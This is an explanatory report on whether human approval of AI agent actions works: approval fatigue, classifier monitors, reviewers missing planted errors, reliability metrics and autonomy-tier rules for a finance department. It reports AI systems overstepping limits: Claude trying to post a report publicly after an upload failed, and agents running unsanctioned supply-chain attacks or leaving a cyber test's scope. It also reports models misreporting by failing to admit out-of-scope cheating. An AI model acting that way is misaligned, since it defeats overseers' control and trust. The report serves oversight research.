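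| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

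Anthropic was defending its own product decision, and the testers had no code or money of their own at stake, so people may do better in real work. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were obviously dangerous. The 89% figure also doesn't measure how many harmless commands the classifier would block. Willison (2026), a software blogger, agrees that constant confirmation requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands. He wants independent verification of the company's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in outside material.

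Replacing a tired reviewer with a good classifier may make an agent safer, but it still reduces human oversight. A company that switches to auto mode should record a higher autonomy level. It can record the classifier as a safeguard, much as the finance department would record a spending cap.

Two smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that people tire of prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The proposed remedy, ConLeash, limits each "Always Allow" to a boundary, such as one folder or one company's e-mail addresses, so an impatient click does less damage. Participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as those in ordinary prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' handling of files and traces 105 of them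 partly to user review. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports and uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating a long run of approvals as a sign of growing trust, since habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver could produce the same record. Likewise, the rise in automatic approval in Anthropic's February figures could mean that users trusted the agent more or that they were tired of clicking.

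### What a prompt leaves out

Even an attentive reviewer can approve a harmful action if the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a Python file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. The finance department would have the same problem if its payment prompt showed an invoice number without the payee's bank account.

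Approval also covers only the actions that trigger a permission request. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that respected every permission boundary and still did more than anyone had asked. When a user refuses a request, an agent may look for another way to reach the same goal, which helps only if the user objected to the method rather than the goal.

Anthropic reports a similar incident inside the company. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. The user had wanted the report stored but had never agreed to make it public. A record of approved requests would not have shown this difference, because the danger came from an action the user had not thought to forbid.

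### Checks that miss the error

Failing to read a prompt is only one way for oversight to fail. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), participants usually checked the agent's work, but their checks often could not have revealed the error. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent wrote correct code on two tasks, made an error that the supplied tests caught on two, and made a "silent" error that passed those tests on the other two. Participants were warned in the instructions that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

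People fixed only 28 of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had results. The records show where the checking broke down:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

The other two fixes came from less targeted checking or from editing the code directly. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example could not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases across the study, people produced evidence that exposed the error but didn't recognise it.

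People's confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had caught the error. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of their time without typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. A company that measured oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore give its most careful reviewers the lowest scores.

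Programming skill also mattered, with beginners fixing 16.7% of silent errors and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For the finance department, this suggests choosing reviewers who understand payments over those who have used the agent most.

Dissanayake and colleagues connect their results to older research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation instead of checking it independently. In 1983, Bainbridge described a related problem, which is that automation turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need when they have to step in.

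People fixed 8% of the silent errors in one task and 75% in another, so the success rate depends on which errors the researchers planted. The tasks were also short laboratory exercises rather than programmers' own projects, and several participants regarded them as low-stakes. Even so, the study separates three things that an approval log merges: how careful people feel, what they do and whether they fix the error. It uses the term "effective oversight" only for the last of these, a stricter test than whether supervision takes place.

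### Testing an approval claim

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* would require a company that claims human approval of every material action to show that the approvals are substantive. If its logs show people approving by reflex, assessors would classify the agent at the next autonomy tier up, regardless of its settings. The draft proposes several kinds of evidence, none of which is enough alone.

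| Evidence | Sign of approval by reflex | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approve | A second or two, whatever the amount | The payments are simple and familiar |
| Edits and rejections | Almost none | The agent is rarely wrong |
| Planted errors | Reviewers approve them | The planted errors are harder to spot than real ones |

Planted errors help most because the company knows how many there are. Suppose the payment agent makes 400 proposals and reviewers reject four. That 1% rejection rate could mean that four proposals were wrong and reviewers caught them all, or that 20 were wrong and they missed at least 16. To tell these cases apart, the department can insert proposals with a wrong account number and have the software block payment on any that a reviewer approves.

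Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the share that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

A measured catch rate can replace the invented one in the earlier rule for when a review pays for itself. With a 2% error rate and a $2 review, a catch rate of 80% gave a break-even loss of $125. At the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, the break-even loss would be about $735, and at 5% it would be $2,000. These figures assume that even a poor review takes $2 of staff time, whereas a two-second click costs less and gives less protection.

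Testing can change the behaviour it measures. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained just six people, so the result is tentative. If it holds, telling reviewers about each planted error would make them more alert for the next proposal and inflate the score. A department should therefore withhold the results until the test ends if it wants to measure ordinary attention, but could reveal them immediately if it wants to improve attention.

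When an agent works alone and asks for help only when unsure, assessors need to test the handoff separately. The draft proposes measuring whether the agent asks at the right time, how long the person takes to acknowledge the request and how long they take to gain competent control. Assessors would also check what information reaches the person, whether the work remains intact and what the agent does during the delay. Suppose the payment agent flags a suspicious supplier at 10:00. An employee opens the alert at 10:04 but doesn't understand it until 10:15. If the agent pays the same supplier twice more in those 15 minutes, the handoff has failed even though the employee opened the alert within four minutes.

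An outside assessor can't do all this in a laboratory, because the evidence has to come from the deployment's approval logs. The draft reports no trials of these measures, so nobody yet knows what catch rate or approval time would distinguish substantive review from reflexive approval at a bank.

Approval logs also miss supervision that happens elsewhere. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and identified four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. An approval log might record none of these. The company could test the manager who watches the reminder agent by adding a wrong recipient to a batch of e-mails that the software will not send, then timing how long the manager takes to stop the batch. The test could show that an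 agent without approval gates has more effective oversight than its settings suggest.

### When oversight becomes an excuse

Poor oversight can do harm beyond missing errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that such policies give agencies a false sense of security. People can't reliably correct an inaccurate or unfair algorithm, but the promise of human oversight makes the algorithm easier to adopt and reduces the scrutiny it receives. The agency can then avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

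Green wrote about government algorithms before LLM agents were in wide use, but some risk schemes for agents contain the loophole he describes. Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, for example, the payment agent gets the lightest tests because people approve its payments.

The newer experiments support his warning but don't show that human oversight always fails. Claude Code users rejected many plans even though they approved nearly every command. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people fixed 28% of silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain, but people also aimed their checks better and interpreted the evidence better, rather than simply checking more often.

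A company can close the loophole by giving credit only for oversight it has measured. The finance department would relax the tests for its payment agent only after counting how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

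## Do more capable agents need less oversight?

Checking an agent's work takes time, and reviewers often miss errors. A company would save money if better agents needed less checking. An agent that makes fewer mistakes gives reviewers less to catch, but an agent can become able to complete more tasks without getting better at recognising its own failures or following its instructions. It needs to be good at both before a company can safely let it work unsupervised.

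### The deployment-overhang argument

In its February study of agent use, Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The best support comes from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

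However, the success rate covers only the hardest category of task, while the intervention figure is an average over all sessions, so staff may have helped as much as before with the hardest tasks. Claude judged both the difficulty and the success of each task. The post also gives no starting success rate, so the rate could have risen from 45% to 90%, or from 20% to 40% with most of the hardest tasks still failing.

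Supervision fell as results improved, which suggests that better agents need less of it, at least when experienced people use them for coding. Even at face value, the figures fit this conclusion better than they fit an overhang, which is a gap that remains after people have adjusted. The fall to 3.3 interventions doesn't show whether 3.3 is still more than the agent needs. Anthropic could test this by giving the same model the same tasks under two amounts of supervision and comparing the results.

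Anthropic's other evidence is how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median turn lasts only about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly, without a jump when Anthropic released a new model, so Anthropic infers that capability was not the only limit on turn length. That is reasonable, though users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, which could also make the rise smooth. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, so the figure also depends on who is using the product.

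Anthropic then compares these turns with METR's time horizon. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes, but this is the time Claude took, while METR's figure is the time a person would need. The full gap of more than four hours exists only if Claude works at human speed. If it works seven times as fast, a 42-minute turn contains 4.9 hours of human work and the gap disappears.

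A user may also be sensible to stop an agent well short of the task length at which half its attempts fail. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable, but concludes that people give models less latitude than they can handle. To support this conclusion, the comparison would need estimates of how long a person would take to do the work in those turns and how often Claude got it right.

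Software is also easier to check than work in law, medicine or finance, where Anthropic says checking the output may take as much expertise as producing it. Evidence from Claude Code is therefore a weak reason for the finance department to relax its approvals.

### Four kinds of reliability

The case against relaxing supervision starts with how agents fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve metrics.

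| Dimension | What the metrics measure | A failure in the finance department |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of one task give similar results, actions and costs | The agent pays an invoice on one run and rejects it on the next |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, format changes and rewording | It handles "pay this invoice" but not "settle this bill" |
| Predictability | How well its stated confidence matches its results | It is 95% sure of a payment to the wrong account |
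| Safety | How often it breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | It refunds more than the customer paid |

For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share s of its runs, the consistency of its outcomes is

outcome consistency = (2s − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each run ten tasks five times and succeed in 80% of runs. The first always succeeds on eight tasks and always fails on two, so it scores 1. The second succeeds on four runs out of five for every task, so it scores 0.36. The company could give the first agent the eight tasks it can do and keep the other two for people. With the second agent, any task could fail on any run, so somebody would have to check them all.

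A high consistency score is not enough by itself, since an agent that fails every time also scores 1. Not all users want consistency, either. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas would be poor.

Each robustness metric is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. If the payment agent gets 90% of invoices right but 72% after somebody rewords the request, its score is 0.8.

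Predictability combines calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. It discriminates well if it is more confident about its successes than about its failures. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence would not help the finance department decide which payments to check.

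### How far reliability rose with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, the general-assistant benchmark, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 that contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each request, made tools fail 20% of the time, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

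Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. Its overall reliability figure averages consistency, predictability and robustness and leaves safety separate. Dividing the 15 agents into three groups by accuracy gives these averages:

| Group | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five least accurate | 33% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
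| Middle five | 56% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Five most accurate | 77% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

More accurate agents are more reliable on this measure. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92. Rabanser and colleagues still call the improvement small, because accuracy more than doubles from the first group to the last while reliability rises by only 0.12. The two scales have no common unit, so it is hard to judge whether 0.12 is small or large.

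About 70% of that rise comes from predictability, and the predictability score partly measures accuracy. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Its score would rise as it became more accurate, even though its confidence still carried no information. Consistency, which depends less directly on accuracy, rose by only 0.05.

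Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more in their results because they have more ways to approach a task.

Discrimination may matter most for oversight, because an agent that works alone until it is unsure has to be less confident when it is likely to be wrong. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scored 0.54, while one with 74.6% accuracy scored 0.75. A company that wants its agent to handle the easy cases and escalate the rest might reasonably choose the less accurate agent.

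The safety results give more support to the idea that more capable agents need less oversight. The least accurate agent broke rules in about 33% of tasks, and the most accurate in about 1%. However, another agent, with 79.0% accuracy, was nearly as accurate as the best one but broke rules in about 6% of tasks. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which should worry anyone using an agent for payments.

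The study covers only two benchmarks, uses only one agent framework for each, and relies on a language model to judge violations. An audit found that agents could reach the GAIA answers, for example by visiting online copies of the benchmark, so the team closed those routes for the final version. The newest models the study tested are less capable than GPT-6 Astra.

One objection is that the problem will disappear once agents are good enough, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan agree, but only for near-perfect agents. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, they suggest that high-stakes work without supervision needs accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops being a separate concern. For an agent making payments, that range runs from one error in 1,000 payments to one in 100,000. They acknowledge that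 a straight-line projection of their own results would put agents at 100% reliability within three years. They don't expect a straight line because, in their stated judgement, going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Staying within authorised scope

The payment agent's error rate comes from tests on invoices. It doesn't measure whether the agent will do something nobody asked for, such as changing a supplier's details to get a blocked payment through.

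The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach their targets through software or suppliers the targets trust. Astra completed one on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, The Next Web, 2026). AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the figures don't estimate how often the released product would do the same.

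The rates count only completed attacks, so skill may explain part of the difference. Sol may have attempted attacks more than 6.3% of the time but failed at some of them. If so, Astra may be no more inclined than Sol to exceed its instructions, but its owner still has more reason to worry, because a more capable agent is more likely to succeed when it does.

AISI has also investigated a real incident in which agents acted outside the limits of a cyber test. It found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

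The instructions may have contributed. OpenAI explains that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't cover what they could do with open internet access. A clearer prompt might have prevented some of the actions. But a company's instructions will also have gaps, and an agent that treats a gap as permission needs software-enforced limits.

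Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is a poor check. AISI has tested models for what it calls cheating, meaning actions outside the scope of the task. Every model it tested attempted this, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Cheating can also inflate a capability score, because a model that exploited the test may appear to have solved a hard problem. If an evaluator raised an agent's autonomy level because of that score, the agent would gain freedom through behaviour that should count against it.

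OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). This means OpenAI treated staying within scope as a condition that greater capability could not offset, though it is one company's decision rather than a measurement.

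None of this proves that more capable agents are generally less obedient. On the customer-service tasks in Rabanser and colleagues' study, the most capable models from each company broke the fewest rules. Greater capability seems to go with more compliance in some settings and less in others, so a company has to measure compliance in its own deployment instead of inferring it from the agent's capability.

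### What a lower error rate does to review

Under the earlier review-cost rule, a review is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. Suppose a new model cuts the payment agent's error rate from 2% to 0.2%. If reviewers still catch 80% of errors at $2 per review, the break-even loss rises from $125 to $1,250. The department can stop reviewing payments between those amounts. It should still review a $5,000 payment, because the $2 review prevents $8 of expected loss.

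Reviewers may not keep catching 80%, though. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* cites decades of research in which people who monitored a competent automated system became slow and disengaged. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the catch rate also fell as people saw more prompts. If the department's reviewers catch only 20% of the rarer errors, the break-even loss becomes

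$2 ÷ (0.002 × 0.2) = $5,000

A review of a $5,000 payment now costs exactly as much as it saves. The effect is easier to see over 10,000 payments of $5,000 each, assuming that an error loses the whole amount:

| Agent and reviewers | Errors | Errors missed | Loss from missed errors | Loss plus cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, reviewers catch 80% | 200 | 40 | $200,000 | $220,000 |
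| New agent, reviewers catch 80% | 20 | 4 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| New agent, reviewers catch 20% | 20 | 16 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| New agent, no review | 20 | 20 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The new agent makes a tenth as many errors, but if reviewers become less attentive, the number that get through falls only from 40 to 16. Restoring the 80% catch rate would save $60,000, so the department could spend up to $6 more on each review and still do no worse than with no review. The figures therefore support improving review at least as strongly as reducing it, although a manager who compares the last two rows could fairly conclude that the reviews waste money.

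Reviewers might catch more errors if the department planted some so that they saw errors more often, or if the prompt showed the payee's bank details. Software may be cheaper still. Suppose an automatic check against the supplier ledger costs 10 cents and catches half the errors, preventing $5 of expected loss on each $5,000 payment. A $2 review would then be worthwhile if the reviewer caught 80% of the remaining errors, preventing another $4 of loss, but not if the reviewer caught only 20%, preventing $1. The department could then stop routine reviews by inattentive staff because the automatic check had reduced the expected loss, and not just because the agent had improved.

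Companies also tend to give better agents bigger jobs. If the department lets the new agent pay $50,000 invoices, the expected loss per unreviewed payment is $100, the same as when the old agent paid $5,000 invoices. The new agent therefore needs as much supervision as the old one did, even though it makes errors a tenth as often.

### Rules for changing an autonomy level

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from testing into real use, with higher minimums for more autonomous agents. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable working alone. They leave the exact thresholds to each organisation and warn that good reliability scores alone don't justify deploying an agent. Under such a rule, measured performance limits how much autonomy an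 owner may grant, but the owner can still grant less.

A falling rejection rate would be a poor measure for the finance department to use, because it could mean either that the agent is making fewer errors or that reviewers are missing more of them. If the department raised the agent's autonomy whenever rejections fell, it would sometimes do so because reviewers were checking the work poorly.

An independent audit of a random sample avoids this. If the audit finds no errors in n payments, the department can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 ÷ n, as long as the errors are independent of one another. With reviewers who catch 80% of errors, it could raise its approval threshold in steps:

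| Payments audited without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75% | $333 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | $1,250 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $2,500 |

The department should fix the sample sizes in advance. If it keeps checking and raises the threshold after any lucky streak, its confidence will be lower than 95%. This method also can't rule out rare disasters. Showing that an error occurs less than once in 100,000 payments would take about 300,000 error-free payments, so a spending cap is a more realistic defence.

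A low error rate is only part of the evidence a company needs before it reduces supervision of an agent. The rest depends on which kind of supervision it wants to remove. The autonomy tiers in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggest two tests.

| Proposed step up | Evidence about the agent | Evidence about the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From approval of every payment (T2) to escalation of doubtful ones (T3) | Few errors in an audited sample, high escalation recall, and lower confidence when it is wrong | Staff respond in time and understand the case |
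| From escalation (T3) to no approval (T4) | No attempts at prohibited actions in repeated runs, including runs with hostile instructions and requests outside its domain | Software blocks such actions, and the agent can halt safely, preserve its data and undo its changes |

The department can collect much of the evidence for the first step while its approval gate is in place. It would not mention the gate in the agent's instructions, record which payments the agent escalated, and compare those escalations with the audit. The most accurate agent in Rabanser and colleagues' study, whose discrimination was close to chance, might well fail this test.

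Reducing an agent's autonomy should require much less evidence than increasing it. One breach of a pass-or-fail floor, such as an attempt to change a supplier's bank details, is enough reason to suspend the payment agent. A new model is a reason to retest, even if it scores higher on every benchmark. For platforms where many teams build their own agents, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that software enforce a maximum autonomy tier, so that no team can promote its agent past that tier without going through a defined gate.

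Lowering an agent's autonomy level after an incident helps only if the added supervision works. If the department's reviewers catch 5% of planted errors, sending them every payment would formally lower the agent's autonomy level but prevent few repeat incidents. The department would do better to reduce the agent's agency, for example by letting it draft payments but not send them, until its reviewers can pass a test of how well they catch errors.
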